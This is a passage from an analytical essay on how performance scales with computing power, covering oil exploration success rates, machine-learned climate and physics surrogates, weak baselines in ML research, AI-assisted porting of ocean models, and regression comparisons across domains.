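| Exxon, Netherlands offshore | Exploration | 70% | 47% |
| Texaco, Louisiana | Exploration | 62% | 33% |
| Mobil, South Texas | Development | 84% | 70% |

Development wells prepare a known reservoir for production, so they succeed more often than exploratory wells. Exxon counted any find as a success, even one too small to be worth developing. Bohi gave the most weight to Amoco's data and concluded that 3D surveys raised the success rate of exploration from about 20 to about 50 percent.

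The Amoco difference is too large to be chance, but the company used 3D surveys for only 38 of the 272 exploration wells. Because 3D was expensive, companies tended to use it where they expected the greatest benefit, so the prospects that received a 3D survey may already have been better. The Texaco comparison is based on only 14 wells.

Mobil's test came closest to an experiment. The company and its partners ordered a 3D survey of one area, but the data were going to arrive eight months late, so they began drilling with 2D data. In 1991 and 1992, they drilled 32 wells using 2D data and 37 using 3D data. The success rate was 14 percentage points higher for the 3D wells, a difference that could be due to chance. But the 3D wells also found 14 percent more oil and gas on average, not counting dry holes, and their earnings were worth twice as much after seismic and drilling costs.

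Bohi estimates that 3D surveys reduced the average cost of finding oil and gas by 40 percent, but his own assumptions give a reduction of 52 percent. If a company spends $50 million on drilling, $20 million on seismic surveys and $30 million on other exploration, doubling the seismic costs raises the total from $100 million to $120 million. If the company then finds 2.5 times as much oil and gas, each unit costs 48 percent of what it did before.

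None of these comparisons isolates the effect of computing power, because a 3D survey also collects far more measurements. A direct test would process the same recordings with different amounts of computation, have geologists choose drilling sites from each image, and compare the wells' success rates.

### Success rates since the 1940s

The US drilling record is much longer. Thompson, Ge and Manso write that the success rate rose from 10 percent in the 1940s to 70 percent in the 2010s. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives a higher starting rate in *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Exploratory Wells, Selected Years, 1949-2010*. The last column below leaves out gas wells and divides the number of oil wells by the combined number of oil wells and dry holes.

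| Year | Oil wells | Gas wells | Dry holes | Success rate | Success rate without gas wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 1,406 | 424 | 7,228 | 20% | 16% |
| 1965 | 946 | 515 | 8,005 | 15% | 11% |
| 1981 | 2,651 | 2,522 | 12,400 | 29% | 18% |
| 2000 | 288 | 657 | 1,341 | 41% | 18% |
| 2007 | 806 | 2,794 | 1,582 | 69% | 34% |
| 2010 | 668 | 1,044 | 1,093 | 61% | 38% |

Much of the rise in the success rate after 2000 came from gas. Between 2000 and 2007 the number of successful gas wells more than quadrupled, while the number of dry holes rose by only 18 percent. Many of the new wells were probably in shale, where companies often know that gas is present and mainly need to find out whether they can extract it profitably. The success rate excluding gas wells rose too, but this figure is rough because some of the dry holes were attempts to find gas.

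The success rate of drilling did not closely follow improvements in seismic technology. *U.S. Wildcat Success Rate Figures 1946-88 Reveal Disturbing Trend* (Leckie, 1990) covers only wells meant to discover new fields. Companies began introducing digital seismic recording in 1964, but success rates from 1966 to 1970 were among the lowest of the period. The rate rose sharply in the 1970s, then fell from 19 to 14 percent in the 1980s, although exploration technology kept improving.

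The official counts also contain errors. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Correcting wildcat success*, reports on completed wells can arrive up to five years late, and the EIA's files from 1987 onward had missing and duplicate records.

Offshore records suggest a clearer benefit from 3D surveys. In *Reducing Dry Hole Risk with 3D Seismic Data*, Lawrence, Logue and Grimm report that wildcat wells off Louisiana had an average success rate of about 22 percent from 1938, but nearly 44 percent in 1994. They credit 3D surveys, noting that the remaining targets were smaller ones that earlier explorers had missed. Their employer sold seismic surveys, so they had an interest in the result. Worldwide, the success rate for offshore wildcats rose from 26 percent in 1991–1995 to 34 percent in 1996–2000, according to the magazine Offshore. Over the decade, the area covered by new 3D marine surveys grew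 more than elevenfold.

### Technology and depletion

Economists have tried to separate the effect of better technology from the effect of depletion. Forbes and Zampelli (2000), in *Technology and the Exploratory Success Rate in the U.S. Offshore*, warn against attributing higher success rates entirely to seismic technology. The offshore success rate of a group of large companies more than doubled in 20 years, but much of the increase came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the main advances in seismic technology.

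They also point out that oil prices can move the success rate in either direction. A company should drill when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a find and C is the cost of the well. If a well costs $100 million and a find is worth $500 million, any prospect with a chance above 20 percent is worth drilling. If the price of oil doubles and the find is worth $1 billion, a 10 percent chance is enough. The company will then drill riskier wells, and its average success rate may fall even though its images are as good as before. But a higher price also makes small finds worth developing, so wells that would have counted as failures become successes.

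*Technological change and depletion in offshore oil and gas* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2004) compares the oil and gas produced by 933 fields in the Gulf of Mexico with inputs such as wells and platforms. Productivity fell by about 17 percent from 1947 to 1970 as companies moved to smaller fields and deeper water. It changed little until about 1982, then rose by more than 33 percent over the next 15 years as the gains from new technology outweighed the effects of depletion.

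Researchers measured technology by counting innovations reported in trade journals and weighting them by how important the industry considered them. Learning from experience and the spread of existing techniques each contributed about twice as much to productivity as these innovations did. Computing power would account for only part of the innovations' contribution, although it may also have helped companies learn.

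The study measured production from known fields. A companion paper by the same group, *Technological change and petroleum exploration in the Gulf of Mexico*, looked at exploration and found that depletion was the stronger influence for the first two decades, but that technology offset it over the full 50 years. *The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change* examined the cost of finding oil in eight regions of the world from 1981 to 2009 and found significant effects of both depletion and technology in every region.

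These studies support the idea that exploration becomes harder over time, but not that it does so as fast as the BP regression estimates. Managi and colleagues cite an estimate that depletion alone raised the cost of finding new reserves by 12 percent a year from 1977 to 1994. If a lower success rate caused the whole increase, a rate of 40 percent would fall to about 36 percent in a year. Under the BP estimate, it would fall to 26 percent in one year and to zero in less than three.

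### Finding oil beneath salt

The Mahogany field in the Gulf of Mexico is an example of what better imaging can add. Layers of salt, some more than 900 meters thick, lie under about 60 percent of the Gulf. Sound usually travels faster through salt than through the surrounding rock. If sound crosses a kilometer of salt at 4,500 meters per second but the imaging program uses a speed of 2,500, echoes from below the salt arrive 0.36 seconds earlier than expected, and the program places the rock there about 440 meters too high. The salt also bends the waves in ways that are hard to predict, so 2D surveys could not show what lay beneath it.

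Phillips Petroleum and its partners Anadarko and Amoco used 3D surveys to discover Mahogany in 1993, the first commercial oil or gas field found beneath the Gulf's salt. The well went 5,000 meters below the sea floor. Bohi credits migration methods that work with 3D data, including one that corrects each seismic recording before averaging them, so that differences in the paths through the salt do not blur the result.

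By January 1996, however, companies had drilled 33 wells beneath the salt and made only five discoveries, a success rate of 15 percent. Better images had made these prospects worth drilling, but the prospects were still riskier than most. A company that used better images to pursue such prospects could find more oil even as its success rate fell.

Better images can also raise the success rate without finding any more oil. Bohi describes a block in the North Sea where eight prospects had estimated chances of success between 22 and 53 percent based on 2D data. With 3D data, six of the estimates fell below 10 percent and the other two rose above 60 percent. Drilling only those two would give an expected success rate above 60 percent, but the survey's value came mainly from the dry holes the company could avoid.

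The company still has to pay for an adequate survey and follow the evidence. Seismologists often told oil companies that most dry holes were in places that had been poorly surveyed to save money. More computing power would have made little difference in those cases.

### Recent drilling results

The most ambitious exploration wells still fail more often than they succeed. Westwood's *The State of Exploration 2026* (2026) counts 64 "high-impact" exploration wells in 2025, the fewest since its records began in 2008. About 31 percent made commercial discoveries, compared with 28 to 29 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Drilling Contractor's *Westwood* (2026).

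With so few wells, the margin of error for 2025 is about 11 points either way, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The success rate also depends on which wells an analyst includes and when the count is made. KeyFacts Energy published the consultancy's 2024 figure as 25 percent, several points lower than the consultancy's later figure for that year. Another consultancy, Rystad Energy, found a rise from 23 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025, according to JPT's *Africa Remains Global Hot Spot for High Impact Wildcat Drilling* (2026).

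World Oil (2026) reported in April that the first four big wells of the year tracked by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie had all been dry. If each had a 30 percent chance of success, all four would be dry about a quarter of the time, so these results are not evidence that exploration has become harder.

These rates are close to those for offshore wildcats in the 1990s, though computing power has grown enormously since then. The comparison is loose, because high-impact wells are a selected group and may be riskier. Westwood's analysts also think the supply of promising places to drill is shrinking. Better imaging may have kept the success rate from falling, but nobody can tell from the rate alone how far it would have fallen without it.

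### Machine learning and new data

Full-waveform inversion, like neural network training, adjusts a very large number of values step by step to reduce the difference between calculated and actual results. Researchers have therefore borrowed techniques from machine learning to reduce the computation that inversion requires, as in *Frugal full-waveform inversion*.

Programs often save work by simulating only a random sample of the shots in each round. A program that uses 500 of 10,000 shots does one-twentieth of the work per round. But the smaller sample makes the corrections noisier, so the program needs more rounds. If it needs four times as many, the total work falls by a factor of five, equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

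At an industry conference in May 2026, ExxonMobil's John Ardill called for faster adoption of AI in exploration and pointed to automated drilling in Guyana, according to World Oil. Automated drilling may make wells cheaper, but it is not evidence that AI improves the choice of where to drill.

Some recent improvements in imaging have come from better measurements. Westwood's *What offshore seismic trends reveal about future exploration* highlights combining old recordings from towed receivers with new ones from receivers on the sea floor. Companies are also likely to keep reprocessing old surveys. If they applied a new method to an old survey without adding measurements, they could see how much the extra computation changed the image and check those changes against later wells.

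## Machine-learned substitutes for expensive simulations

Scientists often need to run the same simulation many times with small changes. A climate researcher may want hundreds of simulations of the coming century, and an oil company repeats its wave simulation for every shot in a seismic survey. Researchers can avoid most of these runs by training a faster model, called a surrogate or emulator, to reproduce the simulation's output from a limited number of examples. AI weather models are similar, but they learn from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a simulation.

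### Building a surrogate

Suppose an engineer has a simulation that takes 100 processor-hours to calculate how much heat escapes from the plasma in a fusion reactor. The engineer chooses which inputs to vary, such as plasma density and magnetic field strength, and sets a range for each. They run the simulation at a few hundred combinations spread through those ranges and fit a surrogate model to the results. They then check the surrogate against runs they left out of the fit. If the errors are small enough, the surrogate can replace the simulation for new combinations and give an answer in seconds.

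With a few hundred runs, the usual choice is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, often with the correlation

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between two sets of inputs and ℓ is the distance over which the output changes noticeably. The prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of the results already calculated, and nearby runs usually get the most weight. The method also estimates its own uncertainty. If ℓ is 1 and the engineer has run the simulation at input values of 0 and 1, the uncertainty halfway between them is only 17 percent of what it would be with no runs at all. At an input value of 3 it is 99 percent, so the two runs are almost no help there.

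The computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulation runs, so ten times as many runs require 1,000 times as much computation. Developers with larger data sets mostly use neural networks, which can learn from millions of examples and produce whole maps as output. But an ordinary network's output doesn't show when its inputs are outside the range of its training data.

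### Why more inputs need more runs

If the engineer tries five values of each input in every combination, two inputs take 25 runs, three take 125 and ten take nearly 10 million. Spreading the runs more cleverly helps, but the difficulty remains. For a surrogate that assumes only that the output varies smoothly, the error typically falls as

error ∝ n^(−s/d)

where n is the number of runs, d is now the number of inputs and s measures how smooth the output is. This is a power law whose exponent shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. With s at 2, the returns are:

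| Inputs | Increase in runs needed to halve the error | Fall in error from ten times as many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2-fold | 90% |
| 5 | 5.7-fold | 60% |
| 10 | 32-fold | 37% |
| 20 | 1,024-fold | 21% |

Many real problems are easier than this because only a few inputs matter much, or because the output follows a simple formula. A quadratic formula with ten inputs has 66 coefficients, so if the output really is quadratic, 66 well-chosen runs are enough to fit it.

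Climate emulators take far more inputs than the table covers. *Samudra* (Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues, 2024) describes an ocean emulator that reads 158 maps of about 65,000 points each, or about 10 million numbers, but was trained on only 2,900 snapshots. Training on so few snapshots is possible because the simulated ocean passes through a tiny fraction of all conceivable states. What happens at one place over a few days also depends mostly on conditions nearby, so each snapshot contains thousands of small examples. The drawback is that the training data provide no evidence about states the simulation never reached.

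### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate saves computation only if people use it enough to cover the cost of making it. If n training and test runs cost c each, fitting costs F and one use of the surrogate costs q, the number of uses N must satisfy

N > (n × c + F) / (c − q)

In the fusion example, c is 100 processor-hours. Suppose the engineer needs 550 simulation runs to build the surrogate, fitting takes 1,000 processor-hours, and each query takes 0.01. The surrogate then saves processor time overall once the engineer has made 561 queries. Studying how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result with 100,000 queries would take 10 million processor-hours with the simulation and 57,000 with the surrogate, including the time to build it.

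A second engineer has the same simulation but needs to vary 20 inputs, so building a surrogate would require 5,000 runs. The engineer needs only 2,000 queries to search for a good design. Running the simulation directly for those queries would take 200,000 processor-hours. Building the surrogate would take 501,000, which is more than it would save.

In both cases the surrogate is 10,000 times faster than the simulation. A faster surrogate would barely help the second engineer, because nearly all the computing time goes into the training runs. A reported speed-up is therefore a poor guide to whether a surrogate is worth building.

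### Emulators of the atmosphere and ocean

Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) give enough detail in *ACE2* to calculate the break-even point for a real emulator. ACE2 is a neural network with 450 million parameters that simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. One version reproduces SHiELD, NOAA's physical model of the atmosphere. At the same horizontal resolution, ACE2 is about 100 times faster than SHiELD and uses 11.2 watt-hours per simulated year, compared with 8,250 for SHiELD.

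The developers ran SHiELD for two 82-year simulations, which would have taken about 1,350 kilowatt-hours at that rate. They then trained four copies of the network, each for 4.5 days on eight GPUs, and kept the best. Training took about 2,400 kilowatt-hours, assuming about 700 watts per GPU, as implied by the figures for running ACE2. Each simulated year saves 8.2 kilowatt-hours, so ACE2 must simulate about 460 years to save the 3,770 or so kilowatt-hours used by the simulations and training.

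ACE2 can produce that many simulated years in seven hours. Making the network takes more computing than it saves on one more simulation of the past 80 years, but less than it saves on ten. This estimate leaves out experiments run during development. However, anyone who downloads the published network doesn't have to repeat the computing used to make it.

ACE2 is also accurate under familiar conditions. Over a ten-year test period, its errors in average climate were typically 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two SHiELD runs that started from slightly different weather. Training four copies was worthwhile because one reproduced year-to-year changes in temperature much worse than the others.

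In *SamudrACE*, Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025) joined ACE2 to an extended version of Samudra so that the atmosphere and ocean could affect each other. The combined emulator reproduces CM4, a physical climate model from NOAA. It simulates about 1,500 years a day on one GPU, while CM4 simulates 16 years a day on 6,399 processor cores.

| Emulator | Replaces | Reported saving | Simulated years used for training | A known weakness |
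|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2 | Atmosphere | 100 times faster, 700 times less energy | 134, from two runs | Unrealistic response when only carbon dioxide or only ocean temperature changes |
| Samudra | Ocean | 150 times faster | About 40 | Underestimates temperature trends by 20–50% at most depths |
| SamudrACE | Both | 94 times faster, 3,750 times less energy | 155 | Too little variation over periods longer than four years |

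SamudrACE needs less computation than CM4 partly because its ocean grid is coarser. CM4 calculates the ocean at a quarter of a degree with 75 layers, while the emulator uses one degree and 19 layers. If computation grows with the cube of the horizontal resolution, as in a weather model, running CM4's ocean at one degree would cut its computation by a factor of 64, even with all 75 layers.

Adding training data had diminishing returns. Duncan and colleagues trained the ocean part of SamudrACE on simulations of different lengths. For most variables, the error in the long-term average stopped falling at about 80 years of data. The strength of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, kept getting more realistic between 80 and 160 years. In CM4, El Niño returns about every three years, so 80 years of data contain fewer than 30 examples.

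A finer grid also seems to improve an emulator less than it improves a physical model. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version of ACE2 on a four-degree grid and found that it reproduced large-scale climate almost as well as the one-degree version. SHiELD itself became much less accurate at about four degrees. The emulator can learn the average effect of small features from the fine simulation, whereas the coarse physical model has to estimate it from simplified formulas.

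### Force fields for molecules and materials

Chemists and materials scientists use surrogates to follow the motion of atoms. At every step they need the force on each atom, and calculating it from quantum mechanics takes work that commonly grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A machine-learned force field instead writes the total energy as a sum over the atoms,

E = Σ ε(surroundings of atom i)

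where a network calculates each atom's contribution, ε, from the positions of its neighbors within a few ångströms. The force on an atom is the rate at which E falls as the atom moves. The work grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

Because the network's input is only an atom's surroundings, developers can train it on small groups of atoms and use it on large ones. This changes the point at which training saves computing time. Suppose a quantum calculation for 100 atoms takes one processor-hour. By the cubic rule, one for 10,000 atoms would take a million processor-hours. Ten thousand small training calculations would then take 1 percent of the processor time of a single large one, and simulating the atoms' motion may take millions of steps, each requiring another large calculation.

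Subramanian and colleagues report that developers have already used scaling laws to decide how large a general-purpose model of atoms to train and how much data to use. But a force field of this kind misses forces that act beyond its cutoff distance, and it can fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. The million-hour calculation is also an unrealistic comparison, because nobody would run it at every step and faster approximations exist for large systems.

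### Weak baselines

Unrealistic comparisons are common in research on fluids. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline, meaning that the researchers had made the standard method look slower or less accurate than it needed to be. Only 14 used a baseline that the reviewers considered strong.

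McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair test. The first is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a two-dimensional simulation uses a grid of 640 by 640 cells, and a surrogate is only as accurate as the same simulation on a grid of 64 by 64. The coarse simulation has a hundredth as many cells and takes a tenth as many time steps, so it runs 1,000 times faster. A surrogate that is also 1,000 times faster than the fine simulation therefore only matches the coarse one in speed and accuracy.

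The other condition is that the standard method is efficient for the problem. Good methods can be hundreds of times faster than poor ones, and machine-learning specialists may not know which to choose. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten published comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the machine-learned method. The table includes five of the ten.

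| Problem | Published result for machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, first test | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, second test | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
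| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | Up to 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers were leaving out bad results. Of the 76 papers claiming an advantage, 80 percent mentioned speed or cost in the abstract. Only 8 percent did so among 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method widely known to be slower than standard ones for such problems.

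*Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), which discusses the same review, estimates that with strong baselines, 55 of the 76 papers would have reported that machine learning was slower than the best standard methods, and four that it was about as fast. The other 17 would still have reported an advantage for machine learning. The estimate is a judgment, since McGreivy and Hakim repeated only ten of the comparisons.

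The review covers papers available by April 2023 and excludes weather and climate, so its percentages do not apply to ACE2, but its test of equal accuracy does. Watt-Meyer and colleagues also compared ACE2 with a version of SHiELD on a grid four times coarser, which used 300 watt-hours per simulated year. ACE2 used about 25 times less energy than the coarse version and had much smaller errors, so its advantage does not depend on an unnecessarily fine baseline. However, they measured error against the fine version of SHiELD, and only ACE2 had been trained on that version's output. If the coarse version were good enough for a researcher's purpose, ACE2 would have to simulate about 13,000 years before it saved as much energy as was used to produce it.

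McGreivy and Hakim recommend contests on problems that standard methods can't solve or can solve only with great difficulty, and they give CASP as an example. A correct prediction of a protein's measured structure is useful whether or not anyone chose a good baseline.

### A uniformly warmer ocean

An emulator can be fast and accurate under familiar conditions and still fail on the question a climate scientist wants to answer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight AI models from six groups. The developers gave each model the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2024, from which it simulated the atmosphere. All but one trained only on data from before 2015, which left the last ten years as a test.

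The models did well on past climate. Most matched ERA5 more closely than a physical model did, although they had been trained on ERA5 and the physical model had not. They also reproduced the usual effects of El Niño on temperature and rainfall. Some underestimated how much the air had warmed, especially in the last ten years.

Henn and colleagues then asked for simulations in which the whole ocean surface was 2 or 4°C warmer. The results can't be checked against observations, but physical models and theory both predict that the air over the ocean should warm by about the same amount and the air over land by more. NeuralGCM, which combines a physical calculation of air movement with neural networks, and DLESyM, a purely neural model, came fairly close to this pattern. Two other models warmed, but without the extra warming over land. The remaining three whose pattern the paper describes (ACE2.1-ERA5,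 cBottle and MD-1.5) warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land.

These three had also underestimated the warming of 2015 to 2024 more than the others. The ten-year test therefore showed some sign of trouble, but too little to predict that the land would cool. It showed no sign of the problem in the two models that followed recent warming well but failed to warm the land more than the ocean.

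The way a model handles missing data may explain some of the differences. Sea surface temperature has no value on land, so some models need fill values there. cBottle and MD-1.5 used a constant, which stayed the same when the ocean warmed. DLESyM used values from nearby ocean, which rose with the ocean temperatures, so its realistic warming over land may partly come from the warmer fill values. But ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no filling and still predicted cooling over land, and Henn and colleagues conclude that other features of the models must also matter.

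The rules of the comparison also excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorize when particular events happened. An earlier ACE2 that did use carbon dioxide followed past warming closely, but partly for the wrong reason. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and let the ocean warm as it had, the emulator lost much of the warming near the surface. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) explains that physical models keep most of that warming, because a warmer ocean heats the air and sends warmer, moister air over land.

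The same paper reports that hiding some variables during training, and removing their global averages, helped ACE with unfamiliar climates. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested ocean emulators on a simulation of the middle Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. The emulators changed the upper ocean in the right places but by too little, and they missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. Training an emulator to reproduce the average climate accurately did not guarantee that it would respond accurately to changed conditions.

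In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) argues that emulators learn correlations, not physics. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so an emulator learns to change the atmosphere only a little at each step. When the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the emulator may continue to make only small changes and fail to warm the air. His explanation fits the AIMIP results, but it does not explain why DLESyM, which learned from similar data without a physical core, responded much better.

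### Translating simulations with AI agents

Researchers can also make the physical simulation itself run faster. Many climate models are Fortran code written over decades for ordinary processors, while most new supercomputers get their speed from GPUs. Rewriting such a model by hand takes years, and Schmidt says most groups never tried because of the time and expense.

In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, do most of the work of porting FESOM2, a global model of the ocean and sea ice. The agent translated about 74,000 lines of Fortran into C and then into a form of C++ that runs on GPUs from different manufacturers. The scientists planned the work and checked the results, and the port took a matter of weeks.

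The scientists told the agent to translate line by line without improving anything. An earlier attempt had failed because the AI made small simplifications that looked reasonable and were hard to find afterward. With a literal translation, any difference from the original had to be a mistake. The scientists compared the Fortran and C versions by their statistics over five simulated years, because languages and compilers round numbers differently and the ocean is chaotic. Average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006°C. The C++ version then had to match the C version exactly on ordinary processors.

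In one of the most serious mistakes, the agent set a constant to one billionth instead of 0.1. The model ran normally in short tests and became unstable in the Arctic only after about 110 simulated days. A code comment with the wrong value delayed the discovery of the error. The team now tests over one or two simulated years and requires the agent to quote the line of code where each constant appears.

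The first GPU version was 3.8 times slower per node than the ordinary version because it spent most of its time copying data between processors. After the agent removed most of the copying and rearranged the calculations, the GPU version ran 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on the detailed grids. This speed-up is 0.2 to 0.6 of a tenfold step, or about one to three years of growth in computing power at NOAA's historical rate. An emulator gives a much larger speed-up, but the GPU version still solves the same equations as before, so its response to a warmer ocean is just as trustworthy.

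Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, then moved the model from Fortran to JAX, a Python system designed for machine learning. Over 62 simulated years, the two versions' average temperatures differed by about a hundredth of either version's error against observations. The JAX version is not always faster. On the coarsest grid, the Fortran version simulated 88 years a day on four ordinary nodes, while the JAX version simulated 67 on eight A100 GPUs and 113 on four newer GPUs.

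The larger benefit is that JAX can calculate how a result depends on every input at once. The scientists used this to find how the depth of the ocean's well-mixed upper layer responds to a mixing parameter at each of 127,000 points. Changing the parameter at one point at a time would have taken 127,000 simulations. JAX needed one backward calculation, which takes about 4.7 times as long as an ordinary simulation, so the saving was about 27,000-fold. This saving applies only to questions of this kind and over short periods, such as the six hours covered by the paper's maps, because chaos makes the results useless over long ones.

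The JAX version also allows a rough comparison between an emulator and a physical ocean model on the same type of chip. On one A100, the emulator Samudra simulates about 950 years a day and FESOM2 about 21, a 45-fold difference. But FESOM2 has about five times as many grid cells and also simulates sea ice. Per cell, Samudra is only about nine times faster, close to the 10- to 30-fold saving that remained for AI weather models at equal resolution.

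Other researchers are automating the process further. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) describes a system in which agents translate parts of atmospheric models, compare the output with the original, and use measured running times to decide what to improve.

Faster simulations make some surrogates less worthwhile. If translation cut SHiELD's energy use by a factor of 3.7, ACE2 would have to simulate about 1,250 years, instead of 460, to save as much energy as was used to develop it. Training the network would take as much energy as before, but each simulated year would save less. Faster simulations would also let developers run more simulations of conditions that the historical record lacks, however. Watt-Meyer and colleagues plan to train ACE2 on a wider range of carbon dioxide levels. Schmidt describes early results suggesting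 that sudden, nearly random changes in ocean temperature, though physically unrealistic, might help emulators separate causes from correlations.

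## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all five domains that Thompson, Ge and Manso studied, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved by fairly steady amounts, at least after the researchers accounted for the depletion of easily found oil. The gains and observation counts in the table come from their regressions in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

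| Domain | Why better results cost more | Gain per tenfold step | Observations | Ceiling | Other inputs | New method that shifted the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Each further ply multiplies the positions to search | 242 Elo points | 31 | Perfect play, probably a draw | Chess knowledge, search methods | Neural scoring |
| Go | More moves than chess, and positions that are hard to score | 246 Elo points | 104 | Perfect play | Training games | Monte Carlo tree search, then learned networks |
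| Weather, three days ahead | A grid twice as fine takes 8 to 16 times the work | 0.33°F less error | 22 | Chaos in the atmosphere | Observations, data assimilation | Trained networks |
| Protein structure | The number of possible shapes is enormous | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 5 | A score of 100 | Measured structures, related sequences | AlphaFold 2 |
| Offshore oil | Twice the frequency takes 16 times the work | 43 percentage points | 33 | No dry holes | Seismic surveys | 3D surveys |

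The computing power needed grows faster in the games than in the simulations. The computation needed to search a game tree grows exponentially with depth, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computing power. With ten times the computing power, a weather model can have a grid 2.2 times finer and a seismic simulation can reach a frequency 1.8 times higher, which are power laws with exponents of about 1/3 and 1/4. In weather prediction, returns become logarithmic at a later stage because, under chaos, cutting the initial error by a given proportion adds a fixed number of hours of useful forecast. For oil, it is unknown how returns behave at that later stage, because drilling records don't include the sharpness of the images.

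The domains also differ in how much data supports the slope, with five observations for proteins and 104 for Go. Two unrelated quantities have an R-squared of 0.25 on average with five observations, compared with about 0.01 with 104, so the protein regression's 0.87 is less impressive than it looks beside the 0.49 for Go.

In every domain, a new method reduced the computation needed for a given result, but by very different amounts. Stockfish's first neural network improved its play as much as a three- to eightfold speedup would have. Trained weather models reduce computation about tenfold at equal resolution. Rosetta would have needed well over a hundred tenfold increases in computation to match AlphaFold 2, mainly because extra computation improved its predictions so little.

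### Changes instead of levels

If returns are logarithmic, steady growth in computing power would produce steady gains in performance, but two unrelated trends would look the same. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed that even unrelated series without a steady trend can appear related. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random amount. A standard test found a significant relationship in 76 of the pairs. When they instead used the changes from one value to the next (the first differences), the number fell to 8. They suggested fitting regressions to both the values and the changes and interpreting the results together.

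Thompson, Ge and Manso ran this second regression too:

| Domain | Slope from levels | Slope from changes | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Elo points) | 242 | 93 | 38% |
| Go (Elo points) | 246 | 209 | 85% |
| Protein structure (GDT_TS points) | 6.7 | 7.46 | 111% |
| Offshore oil (percentage points) | 43 | 22 | 51% |

The Go result passes the test well. The protein result is weak support, because five models give only four changes from one model to the next. In weather prediction, only the relationship for three-day forecasts remained statistically significant.

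Chess has the weakest result, with changes in computing power explaining just 3 percent of the variation in rating changes and a slope significant only at the 10 percent level. That significance level implies a standard error of roughly 50 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 200 and excludes the original estimate of 242. The two regressions also can't have used the same data, because the one on changes has 82 observations and the 31 observations in the one on levels can give at most 30 changes. Some of the fall in the slope may therefore come from the difference in samples.

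The 3 percent is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction* gives the example of predicting a stock index from its value a month earlier. The R-squared is 0.997 for the index itself and nearly zero for its monthly change, although the two regressions make identical predictions. Monthly changes vary far less than six decades of prices, so the same errors are a much larger share of their variation. The fall in the slope is stronger evidence of a problem, because both regressions should give a slope of about 242 if a tenfold step immediately added 242 points.

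In reply, Thompson, Ge and Manso point out that the test detects only immediate effects. If programmers get a faster machine one year and take three years to adapt their program to it, the improvement comes too late for the regression to link it to the machine. Such a delay is plausible in chess, where Deep Blue's designers spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches on its scoring function.

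The reply is less convincing for weather prediction, because Thompson says forecasts improved abruptly when NOAA installed larger computers. A better explanation is that the test is weak. At the fitted slope, a machine three times faster should reduce the error by about 0.16°F. Observations typically lie 0.19°F from the line, so the difference between two of them would vary by about 0.27°F by chance alone. With 22 observations, a real effect of 0.16°F could easily go undetected.

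Errors in the records of computing power would also lower the slopes. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, give the formula

slope from changes = true slope × (1 − 2v / w)

where v is the variance of the error in one record and w is the variance of the recorded changes. It assumes that the errors in different records are unrelated. For chess to drop from 242 to 93 points for this reason alone, errors would have to make up 62 percent of the variance in the recorded changes. If those changes had a standard deviation of half a tenfold step, each record would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Errors that large are possible in estimates of old machines' speeds. They would barely affect the slope from levels, lowering it by about 1 percent, because computing power in chess grew by more than eight tenfold steps over the whole period.

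Comparing observations five or ten years apart would reduce the effect of such errors and give programmers time to adapt. But the longer the gap, the more the shared trends would again affect the result.

### Logarithmic formula or power law

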